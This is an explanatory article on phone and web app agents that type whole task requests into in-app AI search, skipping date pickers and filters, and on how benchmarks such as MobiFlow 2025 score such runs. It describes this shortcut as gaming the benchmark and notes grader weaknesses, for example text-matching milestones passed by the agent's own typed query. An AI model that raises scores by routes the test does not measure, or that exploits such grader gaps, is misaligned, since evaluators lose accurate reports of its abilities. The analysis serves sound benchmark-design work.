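# AI agents that use in-app search to skip interface steps, and what this does to benchmark scores

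## How AI agents operate apps and how their success is scored

An app agent is an AI model that operates a phone app or a website by reading the screen and then tapping, typing and scrolling. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find me a hotel", and the model works through the app one action at a time. Researchers compare app agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The main result is usually the share of tasks an agent completes.

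That share can depend on the app's search feature as well as the agent's skill. Some apps have in-app AI search, which interprets requests in ordinary language instead of only matching keywords. An agent that types all the details of its task into this kind of search box can skip most of the menus, filters and date pickers, which raises its score. Doing the same in an app that has only ordinary search lowers its score. In *MobiAgent*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) reported both effects for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

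### The agent loop

In Zhang and colleagues' own agent, for example, the model's prompt contains a screenshot, the task, a list of the actions so far and five permitted actions: click, swipe, input (type text), wait and done. The model replies with its reasoning and one action. For a click, it only describes the target, such as "the search button", and a second, smaller model finds its position on the screen. The phone executes the action, and the model gets a new screenshot. This repeats until the model outputs "done" or reaches a step limit. The full record of screens and actions from one attempt is called the agent's trajectory.

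Other agents use a similar loop but different inputs. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes web agents built for Microsoft that receive the last three screenshots and all their earlier reasoning and actions. Some agents read the screen's structure, a machine-readable list of its buttons and text fields, instead of the screenshot or alongside it. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) compares smartphone agents of all these kinds.

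An everyday task might be to find a hotel in Hong Kong from the 25th to the 28th, for at most $150 a night, with a guest rating of at least 4 out of 5. In a typical booking app, a person needs eight actions to run the search: tap the destination field, type the city, pick the suggestion, open the date picker, tap the first date, tap the second, confirm, and start the search. Filtering the results takes four more: open the filter panel, set the price, set the rating, and apply both. The person has then taken twelve actions before looking at any hotels.

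Step counts from real apps are close to this. Chen and colleagues had people carry out each task in their benchmark and recorded the steps. In the travel app Expedia, a search for a room in Paris with fixed dates and two guests took eight steps, and a similar search in Hong Kong with a parking filter took twelve. In Google Maps, listing nearby hotel rooms took three steps. Restricting the list to rooms for four adults brought the count to seven, and adding a minimum rating brought it to ten. Most of the steps are spent setting conditions, which a good search box could handle instead.

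Agents that go through the interface also need many steps. Awadallah and colleagues show a complete run in which one of their models looks up the Legoland hotel in Carlsbad on the travel site Orbitz. The run takes 16 actions, counting the final answer, which correctly reports that the hotel is sold out. Seven of the actions are spent on the date picker. The agent clicks once to open it, four times to page forward to October, and twice to choose the dates. Other kinds of tasks can take many steps too. For *MAS-Bench* (2025), three experienced users performed each of the benchmark's 139 phone tasks, and the researchers kept the shortest attempt at each. These attempts averaged 9.27 steps for tasks within one app and 17.66 for tasks that cross between apps.

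### Two kinds of model, two kinds of score

The models in app agents fall into two groups. General-purpose models, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, have many uses, including operating apps. GUI-specialised models, such as UI-TARS, are trained mainly to operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs), the windows, buttons and menus of ordinary software.

General-purpose models clearly outperformed GUI-specialised ones in two recent comparisons. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 350 tasks in 94 commercial Android apps. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0% of the tasks, and the best GUI-specialised one, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 42.3%. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose and 4 GUI-specialised agents on copies of 17 popular apps. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 50.27%, while the best specialist, MobileAgent-v3.5,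 reached 31.42%. Sui and colleagues attribute much of the gap to recovery from errors. They say that when a pop-up or a wrong page disrupts a run, general-purpose models tend to back out and replan, while specialists tend to carry on or repeat the same steps. That may well be right, but we can't tell from a success rate alone how much of such a gap comes from the route an agent took.

The figures in these two comparisons are success rates. Each task i gets a mark yᵢ of 1 if the agent fully completed it and 0 otherwise, and over N tasks

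success rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

Unlike an all-or-nothing mark, a completion score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. In MobiFlow, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, each task has milestones, which are screen states or actions that the agent must pass on the way to success. Passing all of them earns the full mark, and passing some can earn part of it, under rules that the task's author sets. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports both a success rate and a "progress rate", the fraction of subtasks passed.

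Success rates and completion scores can differ widely. An agent that finishes four out of ten tasks and gets halfway through the other six has a success rate of 40% and, if half the milestones earn half the mark, a completion score of 70%. Percentages from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared without knowing which kind of score each one is.

Neither score accounts for the number of steps an agent takes. Chen and colleagues measure this separately with a step ratio, the agent's steps divided by the human's, computed only on tasks the agent completed. One agent, M3A, averaged 0.92 on English tasks within a single app, so it used fewer steps than the people did. Part of the saving came from how steps are counted, since M3A can type a query and press "enter" as a single action. The researchers suggest that part also came from shortcuts such as tapping a recommended item. The human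 demonstrators had instructions to avoid such shortcuts, because recommendations vary by day and by user. A low step ratio is therefore only a hint that an agent found a shorter route.

### Checking the result or checking the route

Early benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a single human demonstration and marked any departure as an error. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents*, had annotators list every acceptable action at each step of 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. Scoring against a single path understated agents' success by as much as 16 percentage points.

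Many benchmark designers therefore turned to outcome checks, which look only at the final state or answer. Feng and colleagues use them throughout. When a task changes something, such as placing an order, their software inspects the app's data afterwards. When a task asks for information, it compares the agent's answer with the correct one. Some tasks require both checks. On the hotel task, an outcome check would test whether the agent ended with a hotel in Hong Kong that is free on the right dates and meets the price and rating limits, regardless of whether it opened the date picker.

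A process check also examines the steps the agent took. One form of process check uses milestones, which can allow more than one route. Zhang and colleagues arrange milestones in a branching graph, and an agent passes if it completes any valid branch. Some benchmarks, such as *ProBench* (2025), separate state-related tasks from process-related ones.

The two checks can disagree in either direction, so *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring them separately. An agent may do everything properly but be blocked from finishing the task, or it may succeed by an unexpected route. In a hotel task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent reached a final screen that looked right without going through the ordinary booking screens.

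How strict a process check is depends on its list of requirements. In another run that Awadallah and colleagues print, the agent had to find five chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, on LinkedIn. It began by opening a web address that already contained the search terms, the city and the sort order, so it never filled in LinkedIn's search form. The process check gave the run 0.94 out of 1, but the outcome check failed it because one of the five jobs was in Verona, a different town. The process rubric evidently allowed the agent to start from a direct address. A rubric that required the search form would have scored the same run lower.

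### Live, simulated and recorded apps

How much researchers can check depends on where the agent runs. With open-source apps on an emulated phone, they can read the app's data directly and confirm, for example, that an alarm is set for eight. But a commercial app's records, such as bookings, are in the company's own storage and on its servers. According to Wu and colleagues, this means researchers cannot read the state they want to check or reset it to a known starting point before the next attempt, and many actions are irreversible, because a message sent or a payment made during a test is real.

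Scoring then has to rely on screenshots. Sui and colleagues point out that the last one is often not enough, since decisive evidence may appear briefly mid-run and then vanish. On the hotel task, for example, the page of a single hotel may no longer show which price filter was on. They therefore have an AI model review the whole trajectory against written guidelines, and its verdicts matched carefully checked human labels in 87.37% of 879 runs. Wu and colleagues also audited AI judges and found a misjudgment rate of 10.2%. Errors of that size matter when two agents' scores are only a few points apart.

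Live apps also behave inconsistently. Feng and colleagues show the same app offering different search suggestions on different devices, enough to lead two agents down different paths on the same task. To avoid this, they built working copies of 17 apps, including the travel apps Ctrip and Booking.com, filled them with invented data and reset them before every attempt. Because the researchers control the data, they can check outcomes exactly. However, the copies include only the functions the tasks need, without live feeds or personalised recommendations. A search box in a copied app does only what its builders programmed, so a score earned there is weak evidence of what an agent would gain from the AI search in the real app.

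Recorded screens are the most controlled setting of the three. The agent sees a stored screenshot and proposes an action, and the software compares that action with a list of acceptable ones. In Im and colleagues' scheme, any acceptable action leads to the same next stored screen. This method is repeatable and takes few resources, and they measured 94.72% agreement with human evaluators. But an agent that typed its whole request into a search box would not see the search results. It would see the next recorded screen if annotators had listed the query as acceptable, and otherwise its action would be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own recordings, an agent that finds a new and correct route fails.

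An app's real AI search, then, operates only in the live app, and that is also where checkers have the least to go on.

### The search shortcut

To use the shortcut on the hotel task, the agent taps the search box, types "hotel in Hong Kong, 25 to 28 November, under $150 a night, rated 4 or higher" and presses search, which replaces twelve actions with three. If the app has AI search, the results may already match the dates, price and rating, and the agent only has to open one. If the app only matches keywords, it may match only "Hong Kong" or find nothing. The agent then has to go back and use the filters, or it opens a hotel that doesn't meet the conditions and reports success.

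An agent takes the search shortcut when it enters most or all of a task's details into a search box instead of going through the interface steps the task was meant to require. Ordinary use of search doesn't count. For example, typing "Hong Kong" into the destination field is one of the twelve steps, and in the Orbitz run the agent typed the hotel's name twice but still set the dates by hand.

Opening a ready-made web address, as in the LinkedIn run, is a similar shortcut. Awadallah and colleagues do not let the stronger agent that generates their training examples use complex address queries that bypass a site's interface. Smaller models find such queries hard to reproduce, and the resulting examples contain none of the clicking and filtering those models are meant to learn.

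The shortcut can be called gaming the benchmark because it raises the score without a matching rise in the skill the test was built to measure. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat. Zhang and colleagues describe what GPT-5 and Gemini typed but do not discuss intent. The hotel instruction does not forbid using the search box, and a traveller who wanted a room would probably welcome the quicker route. Benchmark designers disagree about whether such routes should count.

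The shortcut casts doubt on what the score means. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound evaluation. Task validity requires that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the check reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. If the AI search returns suitable hotels and the agent picks one, an outcome check that records a success is correct, and outcome validity holds.

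Whether a benchmark task is valid depends on what its designers wanted to measure. Suppose an agent finds a hotel through in-app search, without touching the date picker or filter panel. The task is valid if it was meant to test whether a user would get a suitable hotel, but the run doesn't show whether the agent can use those controls. It is also unclear whether the agent would score as well in an app whose search only matches keywords.

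## The 2025 MobiFlow test: GPT-5 and Gemini put task details into search boxes

Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released their results on 30 August 2025, along with their own phone agent, MobiAgent. They compared it with three other models in widely used Chinese apps. Their discussion of the results includes only three sentences about search boxes, but these are the most direct evidence there is of the search shortcut in phone apps.

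### Four agents in live apps

The apps covered travel, shopping, food delivery, entertainment and social networking. For each app, the researchers wrote task templates ranging from simple to complex. A template with a blank for the product, for example, could produce the task "Add milk to the shopping cart". Before the formal test, the researchers generated three test cases from each template. They used only tasks that an agent could carry out in the apps at the time.

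Two of the four agents, MobiAgent and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were specialised for GUIs, and the other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were general-purpose models. MobiAgent uses a seven-billion-parameter model to pick each action and a three-billion-parameter model to locate targets.

The runs took place in live apps, so some failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. The researchers checked every failed run by hand and repeated the test if the cause was a fault in the app, a lost connection or a task that turned out not to exist. They deducted marks when an agent could not finish a task or stop properly.

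MobiAgent had the highest completion rate in most of the apps. The researchers chart average scores for all tasks and for easy and hard tasks separately, but in the text they give no percentages and don't name the apps with AI search. The apps where MobiAgent didn't lead presumably include some where AI search helped its rivals, but readers can't easily check this without knowing which apps have it.

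### What the two models typed

According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to type a description of what they were looking for straight into the search box, along with its type and specifics like places and departure times. On a ticket task, that might mean typing "train from Shanghai to Hangzhou on Friday after 9 a.m." into the search bar at the top of the app. The usual route has separate fields for the two cities, the date and the time. (This query is invented, since the researchers don't print any real ones.)

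In apps with AI search, the two models could skip most of the complicated steps, which the researchers say gave them "relatively higher" completion rates. In apps without AI search, the same behavior led to "a significant drop". It isn't entirely clear what the higher rates are being compared with, but the contrast with the drop suggests a comparison between apps. "Significant" seems to mean large, as the researchers mention no statistical test.

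They call the habit a "coarse-grained" strategy, presumably because the agent hands the app one large request instead of working through small steps.

MobiAgent uses search too. The researchers give search as an example of a routine that recurs in its runs: tap the search bar, type the query, tap the search button. They built a component that can replay the taps without calling the model. The general-purpose models therefore differ from MobiAgent in how much of the task they put into the query, not in whether they search.

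The researchers don't explain why MobiAgent would type less, but its training is a likely reason. Annotators carried out tasks on phones while a tool recorded each action. The model that picks MobiAgent's actions first learned to imitate these recordings, then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for proposing good actions. For a tap, the reward depended on whether the target the model described was in the right place on the screen. For any other action, including typing, the reward was 1 if the action exactly matched the recorded one and 0 otherwise.

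Suppose an annotator typed "Hong Kong" and then set the dates in the date picker. A model that typed "Hong Kong, 25 to 28 November, under $150" at the same point would get a reward of 0, even if the app could have handled the whole request. Training like this should discourage the search shortcut, and GPT-5 and Gemini never went through it. But the researchers had Gemini 2.5 carry out some of the simpler tasks and added those recordings to the training data, so MobiAgent may have picked up some of Gemini's search habits. The researchers don't describe what UI-TARS typed.

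### How MobiFlow 2025 scores a run

The group scored the runs with its own benchmark, MobiFlow. The same institute later reused the name for a different benchmark, *MobiFlow* (2026), which runs on recorded screens. MobiFlow 2025 describes each task as a directed acyclic graph of milestones, connected by one-way arrows that never form a loop. A milestone might be an open results page or an item in the cart. An arrow from one milestone to another means the agent has to pass them in that order.

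When a milestone depends on several earlier ones, the task's author combines them with AND or OR. With AND, the agent must pass all of them before the milestone can count. With OR, passing any one is enough, so a task can have several complete paths.

After a run, the scoring software checks the agent's trajectory against the graph, one milestone at a time. If it can't find a milestone, it goes back to the last fork in the graph, rewinds the trajectory to the same point and tries another path.

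The software has several ways to decide whether a screen satisfies a milestone, and it starts with the cheapest:

- It looks for particular words, or a pattern of words, in the screen's structure.
- It can inspect the state of a specific element in that structure, or look for an icon by comparing images.
- If the structure isn't available, it can read the text off the screenshot with optical character recognition.
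- It can also give the screenshot to an AI model, which judges whether the agent has reached the milestone.

For a text check, the software moves on to the resource-intensive methods only if the structure is missing or the author has turned off plain text matching. It can also fill in a template's milestones automatically. For example, given "add milk to the shopping cart", it identifies "milk" as the keyword and creates the milestones for it.

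### The hotel task under two graphs

The search shortcut's score in such a system depends on which milestones the author chooses. The two graphs below are invented examples for the earlier hotel task (Hong Kong, 25 to 28 November, at most $150 a night, rated 4 or higher).

A loose graph has two milestones:

1. A results page for Hong Kong is open.
2. The agent has opened a hotel that meets all the conditions.

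A strict graph has four:

1. A results page for Hong Kong is open.
2. The agent has confirmed both dates in the date picker.
3. The agent has applied the price and rating limits in the filter panel.
4. The agent has opened a hotel that meets all the conditions.

In the strict graph, an AND condition means the hotel page counts only if the agent has used both the date picker and the filter panel. If every milestone has equal weight, three possible runs score as follows:

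| Run | Loose graph | Strict graph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the date picker and filters, then opens a suitable hotel | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent types the whole request into an AI search, then opens a suitable hotel | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Agent types the whole request into a keyword search, then opens a hotel that costs $200 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The same run with AI search gets full marks under the loose graph and a quarter of the marks under the strict one. The strict graph also gives the same score to a run that found a good hotel and a run that found one the user can't afford. A graph could accept both routes by joining them with OR, and the validated path would then show which route the agent took.

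In the reported results, putting task details into search boxes was associated with higher completion in apps with AI search. The real graphs for those apps must therefore have accepted this shortcut, at least in part. If most graphs had required date pickers and filter panels, GPT-5 and Gemini would have lost marks in every app by using it.

### Runs that may have passed by mistake

Text matching could also have passed some runs that should have failed. When an agent types a whole request into a search box, the words often stay in the box above the results. A milestone that only requires "25 November" to appear somewhere on the screen would then be met, even if the app had not used the date.

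Automatic milestones make this more likely. The software takes its key words from the task description, and an agent that copies the description into the search box puts those words on the screen. If the software finds them in the screen's structure, it skips the more careful check. Checking a specific element, such as the date field, instead of the whole screen can avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this risk, and it may never have affected a score.

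Their manual checks would probably have missed it, though, because they describe checking only the runs that the software marked as failed. Such checks can only correct successful runs that were wrongly marked as failures. Suppose 60 out of 100 runs really succeed, and the software misjudges 5% of the good runs and 5% of the bad ones. It then fails three good runs and passes two bad ones. Reviewing the failures restores the three good runs but leaves the two bad ones in the total, so the agent scores 62 instead of 60.

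A two-point error hardly matters, but the error would be larger for an agent whose failed runs tend to leave the right words on the screen. Agents that type the whole task into a search box are likely examples.

### How much of the score came from search

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs used the shortcut, or how often those runs succeeded. They also didn't repeat the test with AI search blocked, so it is unknown how much the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini would fall without the shortcut.

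Comparing apps with and without AI search can't replace such a rerun, because the apps may differ in other ways. Those with AI search might have simpler layouts, fewer pop-ups or easier tasks, so an agent could do better in them even if it never used the search box. The samples may also be small. With three test cases per template, one failed run lowers a template's success rate from 100% to 67%, and the researchers don't say how many templates each app had.

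The MobiFlow paper warns that the absolute scores are "primarily for reference", because apps and test conditions change, and considers the relative scores of different agents more accurate. But if some agents rely on AI search and others don't, the relative scores also depend on which apps are in the test.

Suppose one agent relies on the shortcut and completes 80% of tasks in apps with AI search but only 40% in other apps, while a rival completes 65% in both. If w is the share of tasks in apps with AI search, the shortcut agent's overall success rate is

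0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w.

If half the tasks are in such apps, the agent scores 60% and loses to its rival by five points. If three quarters are, it scores 70% and wins by five. The two agents tie when the share is 62.5%. A few app updates that added AI search could therefore reverse a ranking even if neither agent changed.

### Other reasons for the drop

The scores are harder to interpret because agents lost marks for not stopping properly, which included repeating the same actions endlessly. GPT-5 had this problem in 11 app categories and Gemini in 3, while MobiAgent stopped properly in all of them. The researchers don't say how many marks they deducted.

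This penalty could explain some of the drop in apps without AI search. The two problems may be connected, since an agent that gets no useful results from a long query might keep re-entering it. The penalty could also have hidden part of the benefit of AI search, because an agent might find the right hotel with a single query but lose marks for failing to stop. Gemini's scores would be better evidence than GPT-5's, because Gemini had this problem in far fewer categories, but the researchers describe the effect of search for both models together.

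GPT-5 may also have had trouble tapping the right place on the screen. *MobileWorld Update*, a later comparison of models that operate phones without a separate model to locate buttons, left GPT-5 out because of its "relatively weak grounding capabilities", meaning its ability to find the exact position of a button or field. Missed taps matter most on routes with many taps, which are usually unavoidable in apps without AI search. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5 had to locate its own targets in their test. If it did, weak grounding could explain part of its drop, and perhaps part of its preference for typing.

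Zhang and colleagues had an interest in the result because they designed the benchmark and also built one of the four agents. When they announced the work online, they wrote "7B model outperforms GPT-5!" Their remark about search suits that message, because it attributes the rival agents' good results to a feature of the app and their bad results to a crude strategy.

Even so, the basic observation is probably right, since anyone who reads a trajectory can easily see whether the agent typed a departure time into a search box. The claim that AI search explains the difference between apps is plausible and fits what one would expect from the two kinds of search. But it needs more support, because the researchers didn't test it separately from the other explanations.

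### Later tests

The group released MobiFlow 2025 and its agent openly, so other researchers can repeat the comparison and count the queries. Nobody appears to have published a replication, with either the original models or 2026 models.

The closest thing to a follow-up is *MobiFlow* 2026, which retested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and UI-TARS-1.5 on recorded screens, where no live AI search could help them. It notes that most models fall back on keyword searches when a task is unusual, but it doesn't measure the effect on scores. *MobileWorld Update* reports success rates for five newer models on tasks that require only the interface, ranging from 42.7% for Qwen3.5 to 63.2% for Seed 2.0 Pro. Those figures don't show what the models typed into search boxes.

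*DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark for web shopping agents published by a separate team a few months before the MobiFlow test, describes an agent that repeatedly tried to filter and sort products through search queries. The queries failed because only the site's filter and sort controls could do that. This resembles what GPT-5 and Gemini did in apps without AI search, though the agents and sites were different, and the researchers examined individual failures and did not measure an effect.

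Agents can also fail when they use the proper controls, as another example in *DeepShop* shows. An agent looking for cameras between $100 and $300 went to the price filter but couldn't move the slider. It clicked "Go" anyway, and the price range didn't change.

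## What in-app AI search does with a whole request, and where it fails

An agent can type "hotel in Hong Kong, 25 to 28 November, under $150 a night, rated 4 or higher" into two travel apps and get a suitable hotel in one and no results in the other, because the apps' software processes the words differently. Companies have described parts of this software for the shopping apps Taobao and Amazon, the local-services app Meituan, and the travel apps Airbnb, Booking.com and Ctrip. Zhang and colleagues don't name which apps in their test had AI search, so these descriptions can explain why the shortcut would work in some apps and fail in others, but can't confirm what happened in any particular app.

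### Keyword search

A keyword search splits the query into terms, finds the items whose text contains them, and ranks the matches. *SIA* (2026), a paper on language models for shop search, gives TF-IDF as an example of the traditional technique. In its basic form, TF-IDF gives each item the score

score = Σ tf(t) × log(N / df(t)),

where the sum runs over the terms t in the query, tf(t) is the number of times the term appears in the item's text, N is the number of items in the catalogue, and df(t) is the number of items that contain the term. Rare terms therefore count for more. In a catalogue of 10,000 hotels, the word "hotel" might appear in every listing and would then add nothing, since log 1 is 0. If only 100 listings contain "Hong Kong", each mention of it adds log 100, or about 4.6.

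This kind of matching can't apply a limit like "under $150". A listing for a $140 room doesn't contain the term "150", but a listing for a $300 room "150 metres from the station" does. It can't match the dates either, because hotel descriptions don't list which nights have free rooms. If the software requires every term to match, it will probably find nothing. If it accepts partial matches, it returns hotels that mention Hong Kong, whatever their price. An app with this kind of search still needs its date picker and filter panel to apply the dates and price limit.

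Even a small slip in a name can be a problem. *QUERT*, a 2023 paper on search in the Chinese travel app Fliggy, gives the example of a user who typed "Xia Shangri-La", leaving out the second half of "Xiamen". The software couldn't parse this as the Shangri-La hotel in Xiamen. *QUERT*'s remedy was to turn the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and show results for the 20 known queries with the most similar embeddings.

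Search software can also compare a query's embedding directly with those of the items on sale. *HotelMatch-LLM* (Askari, Stergiadis and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to compute the hotels' embeddings and a small one to process each traveller's query, which keeps the search fast. According to *SIA*, shop search has to respond within milliseconds, so companies can typically run only small models on live queries.

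Embeddings help with incomplete names and vague requests such as "a cozy cabin". They are less suited to strict limits, because the description of a $160-a-night hotel is very similar to that of a $140 one.

### How AI search handles a long request

AI search can use a language model to rewrite the request before the matching, to check the results afterwards, or both. Taobao does both. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, give the example of a shopper who wants a men's linen blazer for a beach wedding, priced from 500 to 800 yuan, with no pure black and no large patterns. Their system processes the request in four steps:

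1. A language model separates the product from its attributes and writes several shorter queries, each with the product and some of the attributes.
2. Taobao's existing search engine runs these queries, and the software merges the results and removes duplicates.
3. A second language model compares each product with the original request and discards those that don't fit. It can use the price, reviews, sales figures and text in product pictures, as well as the title.
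4. If this removes many products from the first page, the software fetches the next page and fills the gaps.

Step 1 saves the user from rewording the query until it works. The checks in step 3 replace the filter panel and much of the work of opening products one by one.

The shorter queries are necessary because product records are incomplete. In the researchers' example, sellers of portable air conditioners don't consistently label quiet models as "quiet", so a search that requires that word misses some of them. The problem gets worse with each added condition. If one in five suitable products lacked the label for any given attribute, and the gaps were independent, a search requiring one attribute would find 80% of the suitable products, but one requiring four would find only 41% (0.8⁴).

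To teach the first model which attributes to leave out, the researchers ran searches with different combinations of each request's attributes. A request with five attributes has 32 combinations, including the one with none. They measured the share of relevant results in each search and trained the model on the four best queries for each request.

They then tested the system on 10,000 requests from Taobao's logs and had human annotators judge the products. Their main measure was the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the top 20 results that are relevant and recall R is the share of the relevant products that appear in the top 20. They also tried Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model, in place of their two trained models.

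| Conditions in the request | Ordinary Taobao search | With Claude Opus 4 | With the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 4 or more | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

AI search makes little difference to the score when a request has one condition, but more than doubles it when there are four or more. The hotel request has four: a place, dates, a price and a rating.

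This comparison is cleaner than the one between apps in the MobiFlow test because only the search software changes, not the catalogue or the requests. But it measures the quality of search results for requests that people typed, so it doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

The scores for Claude Opus 4 suggest that an agent could partly make up for a weak search engine by writing shorter queries and checking the results itself. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) includes instructions that tell a shopping agent to write shorter queries. In one example, a shopper wants a beige high-heeled shoe in size 5 with a rubber sole for under $90. The recommended query is "size 5 patent-beige high heel", which leaves out the sole and the price so that the search doesn't exclude suitable shoes too early. The scores for GPT-5 and Gemini might have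 dropped less in apps without AI search if they had written their queries this way.

Meituan's assistant, Xiaotuan, can do even more of the work. *ATLAS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaotuan interprets the request, may ask the user a question, and then calls separate tools to search for merchants, deals, menus and reviews. If the results are insufficient or out of date, it changes the query and tries again. It then writes an answer and shows cards for merchants or deals that the user can buy from. An agent that uses Xiaotuan can therefore skip the filters and much of the comparison between options.

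### Which search box, and which details

An app's AI search may not accept every kind of detail. At Airbnb, the destination, dates and number of guests have their own fields, and the natural language search is for preferences that filters can't express, such as "a quiet retreat for working remotely". *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generated artificial queries to train this search before launch. The language model was instructed not to use exact city names, guest numbers or dates, so a query could include "Christmas stay" but not "25 to 28 November".

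In a sample of 7,165 queries that people typed after launch, the median length was three words, and only 10% had nine words or more. The hotel request has 16 words. A search system that a company tunes to its human users may therefore perform worse on the long requests that agents type.

Booking.com's Smart Filter takes a description and automatically applies the most relevant filters. The company's announcement, *Booking.com Enhances Travel Planning with New AI-Powered Features for Easier, Smarter Decisions* (2024), gives the example of a honeymoon couple asking for an Amsterdam hotel with a good gym, a rooftop bar and canal views. According to OpenAI, which supplies the language model, the feature also analyses reviews, images and listing details, so it can handle requests that no checkbox covers. The announcement doesn't mention dates.

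The difference between Taobao's method and Booking.com's could affect a benchmark score. Taobao's second model checks each product's price without setting a filter that a benchmark could look for. Booking.com's Smart Filter sets real filters, so a milestone that requires an active price filter could count as passed even though the agent never opened the filter panel.

In the summer of 2025, Ctrip's app had an AI assistant, Wendao, that accepted full sentences but was separate from the ordinary search. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route as keyword search, followed by ranked results, filters, a product page and checkout. Users opened Wendao through a floating icon in the mobile app, and about 6% of the 31 million users in the study had tried it by 10 July. An agent that typed a whole request into the ordinary search box would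 presumably have got a keyword search.

Wang and colleagues report that their system was in full use on Taobao from August 2025, after a one-month trial in July. Zhang and colleagues published their MobiFlow test at the end of August. If they tested shopping tasks in Taobao, the result of a long query could have depended on the week in which they ran it.

### The hotel task in both kinds of app

Suppose a travel app has an AI search that accepts every detail of the hotel request. (This example is invented, and the documented systems above may not accept the dates.) Each part of the request then replaces some of the twelve actions on the ordinary route:

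| Part of the request | Actions it replaces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "Hong Kong" | Tap the destination field, type the city, pick the suggestion | 3 |
| "25 to 28 November" | Open the date picker, tap both dates, confirm | 4 |
| "under $150 a night, rated 4 or higher" | Open the filter panel, set the price, set the rating, apply both | 4 |
| The search itself | Start the search | 1 |

The search shortcut takes three actions instead of twelve. The agent still has to open a hotel and check that a room is available within budget on the right dates. If the task includes a booking, the agent also has to choose a room, enter the guest's details and pay.

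If the AI search handles only preferences, it saves the agent just one action. The agent needs eight actions to search for Hong Kong on the right dates and three more to type the price and rating into the AI search box, for a total of eleven, compared with twelve by the ordinary route.

In an app with keyword search, the three actions of the shortcut produce no useful results. The agent has to go back and take the ordinary route, for a total of 3 + 1 + 12 = 16 actions. If p is the probability that the shortcut works in a given app, an agent that always tries it first needs on average

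3 + 13(1 − p)

actions. This is fewer than twelve when p is above 4/13, or about 31%. Trying the search box first can therefore save steps even if it fails more often than it works, provided that the agent notices the failure and recovers. A large drop in completion in apps without AI search suggests that the agents often did not recover.

Fewer actions also take less time. In *AndroidDaily*, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30 seconds per step, so nine fewer steps would save about four and a half minutes. Sui and colleagues stopped each run after 40 minutes, a limit they report the model often reached on long tasks. The model also had trouble keeping track of several constraints, completing 74.2% of tasks with at most two but only 50.0% of those with three or more. A search box that handles the constraints could help with both problems.

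### Empty pages, wrong results and invented facts

The easiest failure to spot is a search that finds nothing. If an agent looking for a hotel gives up on an empty results page, an outcome check will normally record a failure. In the July trial on Taobao, 23% of conversational requests produced fewer than ten relevant products with the ordinary system, compared with 8.6% with AI search.

A dropped condition is harder to see. Taobao's shorter queries leave out conditions on purpose, and the second model enforces them afterwards. Removing that model lowered precision from 0.79 to 0.48, so about half of the top 20 results were irrelevant. The full system still makes mistakes. In a check of 200 requests with several conditions, every product on the first page met all the conditions for 84% of requests, compared with 41% under the ordinary system. An agent that opens the first result without checking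 it will sometimes choose a product that doesn't meet one of the user's conditions.

An outcome check catches this only if it tests the relevant conditions. A check that tests only for a Hong Kong hotel under $150 will pass one rated 3.5. It can also miss wrong dates. If the app ignored "25 to 28 November" and showed tonight's prices, the hotel page could look correct in a screenshot even if the hotel has no rooms on those nights.

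Even a complete and accurate outcome check can miss the same fault. Suppose the search ignores the rating condition and returns hotels that meet all the others, and 70% of those hotels have a rating of at least 4. An agent that opens one of the results at random succeeds 70% of the time. The check correctly passes those runs because the hotels are suitable, but neither the app nor the agent has applied the rating condition.

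AI judges may overlook such errors too. Sui and colleagues compared different models as judges and found that most of the runs wrongly marked as successful contained a small error the judge had missed, such as a wrong item or "a constraint silently unmet".

Results can also be similar to the request without being useful. After the change at Fliggy, the search for "Xia Shangri-La" found the right hotel in Xiamen, but also trips from Xiamen to Shangri-La, a city in another province. *QUERT* counts these trips as highly related, though they don't help someone who wants the hotel. An agent that always opens the first result would have the same problem with an advertisement at the top of the page. An outcome check catches the mistake if it identifies the item the agent chose, but not if it only looks for the words "Xiamen" and "Shangri-La" on the screen.

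Sometimes the error comes from rewriting the user's request. *ATLAS* traces a bad recommendation by Xiaotuan to a rewritten query that replaced the type of food the user asked for. Xiaotuan then accurately summarised the results of the wrong search. To catch the mistake, both the agent and the benchmark's judge would have to compare the results with the original request, not just with the summary.

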